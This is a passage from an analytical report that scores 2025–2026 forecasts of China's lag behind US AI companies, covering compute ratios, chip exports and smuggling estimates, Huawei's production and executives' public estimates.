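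AI 2027 overestimated the gaps between the top American companies, which changes how China compares with them. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals trail it by three to nine months, so DeepCent, at six months behind, would be level with some of them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the top American companies were at most two months apart, so a Chinese laboratory six months behind the leader was behind all of them. One reader objected that the grading didn't name the leader and that different companies were ahead in different areas.

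### What is still open for 2027 and beyond

| Claim | Date in the forecast | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the weights of the best US model | February 2027 | Confirmation by the company or government, or strong technical evidence |
| Leading US company has 15–20% of world compute | 2026–2027 | Estimates of compute used by each company, including rented chips |
| China's main project has 10% | 2027 | One organisation controlling about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute |
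| China only a few months behind as AI takes over AI research | 2027 | The lag once a US laboratory has automated most of its research |
| Slight US lead falls to near zero if chip controls stay weak | 2027–2030 | The lag in 2030, if enforcement has not improved much |

At the pace measured in August, the theft would happen between about April and November 2027. The AI Futures Project has since moved its expectations closer to the original dates. Its 10 November 2026 update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

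In the scenario, a monitoring system detects the stolen weights leaving OpenBrain's servers and the company tells the White House. A real theft might never become public. Linch, another commenter on Harris's post, doubted that outsiders should expect to have evidence of espionage by now. China could also use a stolen model for research without releasing anything, and then the measured lag would not change at first.

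## Think-tank forecasts of the chip ratio and what it would do

*AI 2027* assumed the United States would keep about five times as much compute as China through 2027. Between April 2025 and January 2026, analysts at four American research organisations published their own estimates. Their projections for 2026 ranged from a 49-fold American advantage to a slight Chinese one, depending mostly on how many American chips China would get.

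The forecasts of China's own chip production have been fairly accurate so far. But two of the four organisations expected Chinese companies to buy American chips in bulk if Washington allowed it, and Beijing has let in only a small fraction of what Washington approved.

### What each forecast counted

Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China. A chart in the same article shows a US share of 77% and a Chinese share of 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Both ratios describe the total stock of chips.

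The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) projected how much new compute each country would get during 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's, leaving out both countries' other chipmakers. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculated how many chips the January 2026 export rule would let China buy.

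| Forecast | What it compares | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, April 2025 | All compute in each country | US has roughly 10 times as much | China probably matches American models in 2025 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | New compute each country gets in 2026 | US gets 31 times as much with no exports or smuggling, about 11 times with smuggling | A larger compute advantage extends the American lead |
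| McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei's yearly output against Nvidia's | At most about 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | Large H200 sales help Chinese laboratories close the gap |
| CNAS, January 2026 | Chips China could import and make in 2026 | Up to 890,000 H200 equivalents imported, 390,000 made | The imports would be enough to match the American frontier of the time |

None of the four gave a lag in months, and only Heim attached a date to an unconditional claim about Chinese models.

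The chip figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Huawei making 4% as much as Nvidia is a ratio of 25 in yearly output, not total stocks. Counting chips without adjusting for quality gives a much lower ratio. CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three, and noted that the American chips were also better.

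### How exports, smuggling and yields change the ratio

The Institute for Progress measured all chips in equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. It expected American chip companies to supply 6.89 million of these in 2026 and Chinese companies to make 167,000. The United States would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and its partners the rest.

If D is the number of American chips that reach China, in millions, and factories cannot raise output to meet Chinese demand, the ratio of new US compute to new Chinese compute is

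0.75 × (6.89 − D) / (0.167 + D).

If factories can make extra chips for China, the United States still gets 75% of 6.89 million chips, however many China buys. The table shows the results with and without that extra production, for sales of the B30A, a proposed chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price.

| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China (millions of B300 equivalents) | Ratio if supply is fixed | Ratio if supply can grow |
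|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smugglers divert 4% of American chips | 0.28 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| China buys 45% of all American companies' planned output | 3.10 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Smuggling 4% of American chips cuts the ratio by almost two-thirds because China makes so few of its own. The Institute for Progress took that percentage from an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In 2026, the same percentage would be about 276,000 B300s, worth some $15 billion at the reported price of $53,000 each. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. Malaysia is only one route, so the $15 billion figure remains possible. If smugglers brought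 in half as many chips, the ratio would be about 17.

The chip ratio also depends on Huawei's yield, the share of chips from a production line that work. The yield for Huawei's Ascend AI chips is reportedly 5 to 20%, while the Institute for Progress assumed at least 60% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If Huawei's yield doubled from the middle of its reported range and nothing else limited its output, China's production could double to 333,000 B300 equivalents. The ratio would then fall from 31 to about 15 without smuggling, and from 11 to 8 with it.

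But the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need, probably does limit output. The Institute for Progress expected China to make only enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or 55,000 B300 equivalents. Better yields would leave Huawei with more processors but no more memory to go with them. Huawei also had a stockpile of about 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for it through a front company. While that stockpile lasted, Huawei's output was a poor measure of what Chinese factories could produce.

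The two estimates of Huawei's output behind the 167,000 figure were 62,000 and 160,000 B300 equivalents. Switching from the lower estimate to the higher one reduces the ratio from 56 to 22 without smuggling, but only from 13 to 10 with it, so uncertainty about Huawei's output matters much less if chips are being smuggled in.

The formula also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts as part of China's compute. Moonshot and Alibaba both used foreign data centres, so Chinese laboratories had access to more compute than these figures suggest.

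### How many H200s China was expected to buy, and how many arrived

In December 2025 the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200, which the administration was about to allow. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) estimated that the American advantage in new compute would be 21 to 49 times with no exports or smuggling. They gave a range because the advantage grows as American companies use more 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support. It is faster but less precise than the 8-bit arithmetic that the H200 and Huawei's chips use.

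Unlimited H200 sales would have cut the US advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Khan and colleagues estimated that China could have built training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more.

The rule that followed did limit sales. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. China could buy half as many as those customers had, or 850,000. A comparable AMD chip raised the limit to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, nearly as much compute as OpenAI had worldwide in late 2025. IAPS calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that buying the maximum would raise China's processing power to over 250% above its projected 2026 baseline.

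McGuire considered a larger number, 3 million H200s in 2026, and concluded that China could not make that much compute itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the key question was whether China got a few hundred thousand such chips or several million.

China got fewer chips than either. Nvidia shipped its first H200s there only in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 each, according to The Standard, although Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland and allowed their use in Hong Kong.

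Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported 2025 price of $40,000 to $55,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy 44,000 to 60,000 chips. Large customers may pay less, but even at $20,000 each, it would buy only 120,000, about 13% of the limit.

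AsiaOne also carried a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each, the chips would have brought in $12 billion, five times what the company recorded. Most of them may still be unsold, or the reported number may be too high.

The Institute for Progress formula shows how much this mattered. One B300 equals about 3.8 H200s in processing power. Starting from the scenario with smuggling and fixed supply:

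| H200s reaching China in 2026 | US advantage in new compute |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2 |
| 60,000 to 120,000, as Nvidia's revenue suggests | 10 to 11 |
| 600,000, if the Hong Kong stock enters use | About 8 |
| 890,000, the limit CNAS calculated | About 7 |

These figures probably understate how much making H200s for China reduces the computing power available to American buyers. IFP estimated that, with memory in fixed supply, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s.

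Beijing's reluctance to import Nvidia chips was the main thing the forecasts missed. The Institute for Progress wrote in October 2025 that Chinese restrictions on these imports would probably end soon or shrink, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20, a weaker chip, "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Washington then offered a much better chip, but Beijing kept most of the shipments out for the rest of the year.

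According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, many Chinese officials and analysts worried that relying on the H200 would again leave the country's AI dependent on a supply that Washington could cut off. They now considered a shortage acceptable if it avoided that dependence. CNAS, more cautious than the other forecasters, noted in January that Chinese customs were already blocking the chips and that the uncertainty helped keep up demand for Huawei's.

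McGuire predicted that large H200 sales would help Chinese models catch up, but sales on that scale did not happen. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before the first licensed H200s arrived, so those chips did not contribute to the narrowing of the gap in early 2026.

### Huawei's output

In his median case, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In his high case, he doubled each number. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by half in each of the next two years, while moving to much more powerful designs. Even in the high case, Huawei's share of the two companies' combined computing power would fall because its chips were hardly improving.

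The high case was close to correct for 2025. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware, and Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China that Huawei made about half of domestic sales. That would be roughly 800,000 chips, the number McGuire had called very aggressive. But this count includes models weaker than the 910C, and some of the chips contained dies from TSMC. Huawei's share of computing power was therefore probably at or below McGuire's 5%.

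In the same figures, other Chinese companies together matched Huawei in sales, but the Institute for Progress's estimate assumed that they produced only half as much. If they also matched it in computing power, the ratio with smuggling would fall from about 11 to 10.

In September, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which agrees with McGuire. Perry World House estimated less than 1%, but it counted only Huawei's newest chips and compared them with all its American competitors.

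Chan reported that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, halfway between the 500,000 and 1 million Ascend 950s in McGuire's two cases. A 950PR has less processing power than a 910C, which has about three-quarters that of an H200, so the 750,000 chips would equal at most about 570,000 H200s. If Huawei meets its plan, CNAS's estimate that all Chinese companies together would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s could prove too low.

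Memory was as serious a problem as the forecasters expected. The Institute for Progress relied on a SemiAnalysis projection that the Chinese company CXMT would make 2.2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that by late November no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume. But Huawei was shipping its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer, so the shortage at CXMT did not stop Huawei altogether.

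Huawei has also changed the schedule that McGuire used. In September 2025 it planned to release the Ascend 960, its first chip more powerful than the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that a year later the company moved the training version forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. That would mean a release in early 2027, but it would not solve the problem of making the chips in large numbers.

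### Heim's case that equal models and unequal compute can coexist

Heim expected China to match American models in 2025 and thought this would be weak evidence of which country was ahead in AI. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make as many units or try out as many new products.

If the largest American training run used 5% of all American compute, a run of the same size would use about a third of China's, going by the shares in RAND's chart. A determined Chinese developer with access to enough chips could still do it, but China would have much less compute left for research, other companies' models and serving users. Heim pictured AI systems as "virtual employees", of whom the United States could run about ten times as many as China.

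There is good evidence that training a leading model takes only a small part of a country's compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. Epoch AI found that the top laboratories use little of the world's AI compute.

By the same arithmetic, if the largest American training run grew to 16% of American compute, matching it would take all of China's. Heim thought that export controls "may eventually bite harder" as training clusters grew, and that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. He didn't say when, or at what cluster size, the controls would have this effect.

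That makes the argument hard to test with models alone. If China catches up, Heim can say that he expected it, and if China falls behind, the controls have begun to bite. Three other results would have counted against him:

- China's lag rises and falls with the national compute ratio. This would suggest that total compute limits individual models after all. In fact the lag fell from about eight months to five in the first half of 2026, although China was still adding far less compute than the United States.
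- China serves AI on a similar scale without similar compute. This has not happened at home, where Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after Kimi K3's launch. In late 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion, according to Ostrovsky. Alibaba's whole cloud division, which sells much more than AI, had $22 billion.
- China supports many developers near the frontier. Heim expected limited compute to keep the number down, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all released strong models. This is the best evidence against him, although the number of American companies near the frontier is not much larger.

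Open models also weaken his argument that a shortage of compute would limit China's ability to provide AI services to other countries. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it on their own chips, including American ones. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Such use spreads Chinese models without needing Chinese compute, though it brings their developers little revenue.

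In January 2026 Heim gave Ostrovsky a second reason why Chinese and American models are close, saying he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. If distillation is a large part of the reason, a Chinese laboratory can come close to an American model with a much smaller training run, and the factory analogy explains less of why the gap is small.

His forecast for 2025 had a mixed result. Stanford's AI Index found that American and Chinese models had swapped places at the top of Arena's user rankings several times since early 2025, according to Futurism. On the Epoch index, however, China was one to four months behind in January 2025 and almost eight months behind in December.

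### Analysts who reject compute as the main measure

Chan accepted in his testimony that Chinese laboratories are short of compute. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. If the outcome depended only on compute and a race to artificial general intelligence, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage. But he thinks China is competing in several other races, over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in robots and other machines.

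Chan described how Chinese laboratories get more from their chips. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts, and Alibaba and Moonshot store parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory. He also named smuggling, overseas compute and distillation as likely reasons China trails so closely, but thought distillation could not explain all of its progress.

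American laboratories use many of the same efficiency techniques and can apply them to far more chips. Efficiency is therefore a better explanation of how China keeps up at a given level of compute than of why a compute advantage would not matter. Chan's point about adoption is stronger, because factories and hospitals do not always need the best model, but it does not address the gap between models.

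CSIS accepted compute as the main measure but cared more about how much of it China could concentrate in one place than about the national total. For example, to match a training run that uses 5% of American compute, China would have to direct a third of its own to a single developer.

Others object to the policy of denying China chips. Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society, questioned a main reason for it, the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would win a permanent advantage. A Brookings commentary argued that extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the world market.

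### The score

| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China matches American models in 2025 (RAND) | Level at times on Arena, almost eight months behind on the ECI in December 2025 | Partly borne out |
| Controls eventually bite harder as training clusters grow (RAND) | No date or size given | Too vague to score |
| US gets about 11 times as much new compute as China in 2026, with smuggling but no exports (Institute for Progress) | Licensed sales too small to change the ratio much; smuggling still uncertain | Still open |
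| China's restrictions on Nvidia imports are short-lived or shrink (Institute for Progress) | Beijing was still blocking large-scale imports in November 2026 | Not borne out |
| CXMT makes 2.2 million HBM stacks in 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | No volume production by late November | Not borne out |
| Huawei makes at most about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 (McGuire) | Unit sales close to his high case, with some weaker chips among them | Borne out |
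| Huawei makes at most about 4% as much in 2026 (McGuire) | Epoch AI estimates less than 4% | Still open |
| No Huawei chip outperforms the H200 before late 2027 (McGuire) | Huawei now plans one for early 2027 | Still open |
| China makes the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026 (CNAS) | Huawei's plans suggest it could make more | Still open |

Final production figures for 2026 will settle most of the open chip forecasts. The disagreement over whether export controls slow or speed up Chinese chipmaking will take longer to resolve. Chan thinks they may speed it up over the medium and long term, and cites plans to increase China's output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. If Huawei's output that year is well above 4% of Nvidia's and uses Chinese memory, that would support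 Chan's view.

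## What US executives and officials predicted, from a lead of years to no lead

American officials and company heads usually measured the gap in months or years, often in one sentence at a conference or on television, while research organisations counted chips. In 2023 and 2024, the officials and executives said the United States led by two or three years. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a common estimate was three to six months. By June 2026, it had risen to between six and nine months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next month, some people said the lead had shrunk to weeks or disappeared.

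The claims of a lead of years and of no lead were both wrong. Epoch AI never measured a Chinese lag longer than 14 months, and no Chinese model up to Kimi K3 caught up with the US on its index. Most of the statements described the gap at the time rather than predicting how it would change. The predictions often lacked a deadline, including Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that China would win the AI race.

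### The lead of years, 2023 and 2024

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told a defence conference in December 2023 that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China", according to Breaking Defense's *'Game on'* (2023). She added, "No way are we gonna let them catch up." She was partly appealing to Congress for money to enforce the export controls, because the bureau responsible had the same budget as ten years earlier. Her claim covered supercomputing and AI chips as well as AI in general, so it is only a rough estimate of the lag in models.

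Raimondo's other statements were narrower. In a speech on chip manufacturing, published by CSIS as *Secretary Raimondo*, she said that the United States led in chip design and large language models, but gave no figure for the lead. In April 2024 she called a new Huawei phone chip "years behind" American ones (Fortune, 2024), but a gap in phone chips is weak evidence of a gap in models.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a US commission on AI and national security, gave a similar figure for AI itself. He estimated in a 2024 interview with Gardels (*Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*) that China was "about two years behind" and predicted that it would be "struggling to stay relevant" as American chips improved. He told Bloomberg that the lead was "two or three years probably" and would "continue for a while" (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*).

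Schmidt's reasoning was more cautious than his prediction. He compared the controls to a tax that would delay China without stopping it, because a company can train a large model on slower chips if it uses more of them.

Schmidt withdrew the estimate before the end of the year. "I'm now wrong," he told Bloomberg in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second new model, probably Tencent's Hunyuan, as rivals to the best American ones. On 18 November 2024 he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, Mao and Patel (2024) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*. He had said at the same forum 13 months earlier that America was leading. He now thought the chip controls had "worked for a while", but Chinese companies seemed to have gathered enough chips anyway.

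Schmidt was right that his earlier figure was too high, but he overcorrected, because American companies still made every model at the top of the Epoch index. R1's release made a lead of months the common view in Washington, but Schmidt had stopped believing in a lead of years two months earlier because of Qwen.

### A lead of months

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, estimated days after R1's release that the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead", according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He reasoned that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. His comparison is a simple version of the method that puts R1 one to four months behind on the Epoch index.

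Sacks repeated the figure on 10 June 2025, according to Alper (2025) in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House later clarified that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* reported that ten days later Sacks put Nvidia's lead over Huawei at one and a half to two years.

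A year later Sacks, who had left the White House post, estimated a longer lead. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said on 8 June 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He warned that the United States could lose the race if it created an agency to approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In 2025, when he estimated a shorter lead, he had similarly warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation. His figures agree well with the measurements, though his opposition to regulation is a reason to check them.

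In January 2026 President Trump and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the gap very differently. Trump said three times in nine days that the United States was leading by "a lot" or "a tremendous amount". PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because experts put the lead at only a few months (Tuquero, 2026, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*). Hassabis had said that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*), and on 20 January he put the lag at six months.

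The Epoch index then showed a lag of about nine months, so Hassabis's estimate put China somewhat closer to the US than the index did. The investingLive (2026) summary of his podcast interview also raised the possibility that the two countries would diverge later, as American infrastructure grew faster, but it gave no date or size for the divergence.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Tuquero he expected a Chinese company to match each new best American model after roughly six to 18 months. On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 passed the highest American score of December 2025 about seven months later, near the fast end of his range. By his forecast, a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between October 2026 and October 2027.

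### Jensen Huang's forecast that China would win

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Financial Times on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) gives two of his reasons: American states were considering rules that could produce 50 new regulations, and Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that ran Chinese chips. Nolan (2025) reports that he also blamed Western cynicism and export restrictions.

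Later the same day, Huang said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win. He had also used the word "nanoseconds" in September. But a week before the interview, he had told a conference in Washington, "we are well ahead today", while warning that America could still lose.

Those last two remarks are compatible, because a country can be ahead now and lose later. "Nanoseconds" and "well ahead" are harder to reconcile unless they refer to different things. According to Fortune (2025), Huang said in early December that Nvidia was "generations ahead" on chips, while China's energy capacity was growing "straight up". Chinese models trailed US models by about seven months on the Epoch index in early November.

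Huang had a large financial interest in the subject. The US government still barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, a market he valued at $50 billion, and he argued that American companies needed to be able to serve developers there. That argument is more urgent if the race is close. But Schmidt and Sacks, who did not sell Nvidia chips, also counted electricity among China's advantages.

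Huang's forecast cannot be checked because he gave no date and did not define winning. Raimondo's promise that China would never catch up has the same problem.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday, 16 July 2026. That day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the American lead as "shrinking by the month", but warned that early benchmarks might overstate how well the model handled real work. On Friday, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* omitted that warning and said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

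The second article, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026), relied heavily on Arena's user votes. Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for web-page code and beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking, while costing 40% less. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones, and that further results would probably keep K3 "at the top of the pack". The article also quoted the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one that followed R1.

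Several people used the release to support their views on other subjects. Sacks called it "how you lose the AI race" and warned about regulation, while the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). The researcher Gary Marcus questioned American companies' trillion-dollar spending on AI when China had spent so much less.

Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that by the following Wednesday the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk, who had argued that K3 overturned the usual estimates, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

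Other executives changed their views less. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called K3 "pretty good" in a Bloomberg interview and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). A Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI总裁首次评价Kimi K3，还提到了中美模型差距* (2026), adds that he had seen estimates of a four-month lag. He thought OpenAI still had a huge advantage from its early investment in compute and years of research, and was optimistic that the United States would stay ahead. OpenAI was preparing to go public, so he had a reason to reassure investors, but the four-month estimate is close to the measured lag of about five months.

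Chris McGuire, who favours strict chip controls, still estimated that China was six to eight months behind the United States in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* on 31 July. He said China was "not falling further behind" but increasingly depended on American technology to keep its place.

Axios had noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could restore some of the American lead. American companies did move further ahead in the rankings. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, behind two American models, and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The models that had newly passed it came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The drop somewhat overstates how much the gap widened, because one company can hold several places and Artificial Analysis changed its tests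 in September. But the large American lead on GDPx in November also suggests that the gap had widened.

### How the estimates compare with the measured lag

The measured lags below are approximate and come from the Epoch index, except that the one for June 2026 also draws on CAISI's tests.

| Date | Speaker | Claim about the present | Implied lag | Measured lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
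| December 2023 | Raimondo | "A couple of years ahead" | About 24 months | 14 months at most | Too long |
| 2024 | Schmidt | Two or three years ahead | 24 to 36 months | 14 months at most | Too long |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | US falling behind China | Below zero | US still ahead | Wrong direction |
| January 2025 | Sacks | Three to six months ahead | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 4 months | Close |
| June 2025 | Sacks | Three to six months ahead | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 4 months | Close |
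| November 2025 | Huang | China "nanoseconds behind" | About zero | 7 months | Too short |
| January 2026 | Trump | Leading "by a lot" | None given | 9 months | No figure to check |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | China six months behind | 6 months | 9 months | Too short |
| June 2026 | Sacks | Six to nine months ahead | 6 to 9 months | 6 to 8 months | Close |
| July 2026 | Axios | Commanding lead "gone" | Weeks | 5 months | Too short |
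| July 2026 | Angelopoulos | Chinese open models surpassing closed US ones | Zero or below | 5 months | Too short |
| July 2026 | Brockman | Has seen estimates of four months | 4 months | 5 months | Close |

Estimates of the US lead fell after R1, rose after Mythos Preview and fell again after K3, so speakers were reacting to recent releases. The evidence for the rise is the weakest because it comes mainly from Sacks. He called Mythos "at the level of a cyber weapon", but he may also have been responding to CAISI, which had just estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was eight months behind.

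Revising an estimate after the latest release can be reasonable, because the lag itself drops with each strong Chinese model and grows until the next one. If a Chinese laboratory matches a five-month-old American model every six months, the lag rises from five months to 11 before dropping back to five. Two people can therefore give very different figures and both be right if one speaks just after a release and the other just before the next. This explains much of the movement in estimates between three and nine months, but it can't justify "weeks" in July 2026 or "two or three years" in 2024.

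### The predictions, scored

| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Implied lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Raimondo | The US will not let China catch up | Above zero indefinitely | Too vague to score |
| 2024 | Schmidt | The lead of two or three years will last "for a while" | 24 to 36 months | Not borne out |
| 2024 | Schmidt | China will struggle to stay relevant | None given | Not borne out |
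| November 2025 | Huang | China will win the AI race | Below zero at some point | Too vague to score |
| January 2026 | Sheehan | China matches each best US model after 6 to 18 months | Catch-up time of 6 to 18 months | Still open for Mythos Preview |
| May 2026 | Sacks | Chinese models have advanced cyber abilities in about six months | About 7 months behind Mythos Preview | Partly borne out |
| June 2026 | Sacks | An approval agency for AI could cost the US the race | Below zero at some point | Not scored, as no such agency exists |
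| July 2026 | Angelopoulos | More results will show K3 at the top | About zero | Partly borne out |
| July 2026 | Axios | New US models could restore some distance | Larger than in July | Borne out on rankings |
| July 2026 | Brockman | The US will stay ahead | Above zero indefinitely | Too vague to score |

Schmidt's "for a while" is vague, but he withdrew the prediction in less time than the phrase could reasonably mean. His other prediction failed because Chinese laboratories stayed within months of the frontier and a DeepSeek model became the most used on OpenRouter.

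Sacks made his cyber prediction on 11 May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, so its deadline was around mid-November. Whether it came true depends on what counts as "advanced". Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored less than half the top American models' average of 76.2% in the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, though it completed the long simulated exercise once. McGuire still described open models at Mythos's level as a future development. The same cyber result counts against Angelopoulos's claim, although K3 placed near the top of several other rankings.

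None of these speakers gave a date by which China would lead on a broad test. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, suggests this may be the wrong event to watch for. He thinks perhaps no single Chinese company will ever beat the top American laboratories on everything, but different ones could lead in different fields, as he believes ByteDance has done with its video generator Seedance. If so, China's best general model could stay several months behind while Chinese companies took the lead in one specialised field after another.

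## What Chinese laboratories predicted about themselves

In 2026, several leading Chinese researchers were less confident about China's progress than many Americans. In January, speakers at a meeting in Beijing gave a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Over the next six months, China's lag on the Epoch index fell from about nine months to five, but no Chinese company took the lead. The forecast runs until at least January 2029.

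By late November the predictions were more specific. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot expected flagship models to arrive later, and researchers at DeepSeek thought the lag could reach nine months if Chinese laboratories could no longer distil American models. Releases in the first half of 2027 will test these predictions, long before the January prediction can be tested.

### The Beijing meeting of January 2026

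At AGI-Next, a conference hosted by Tsinghua University, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking firms like OpenAI or Google DeepMind in three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One speaker suggested that even this might be "highly optimistic". eWeek presents the figure as a shared estimate, but some speakers sounded less pessimistic than others.

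Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, was the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. He thought Chinese laboratories' biggest handicap was compute, and said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much.

Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (Z.ai), warned that enthusiasm for China's open models could be misleading. He said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many unreleased models. He was hopeful about researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s, provided companies gave them some relief from constant product launches.

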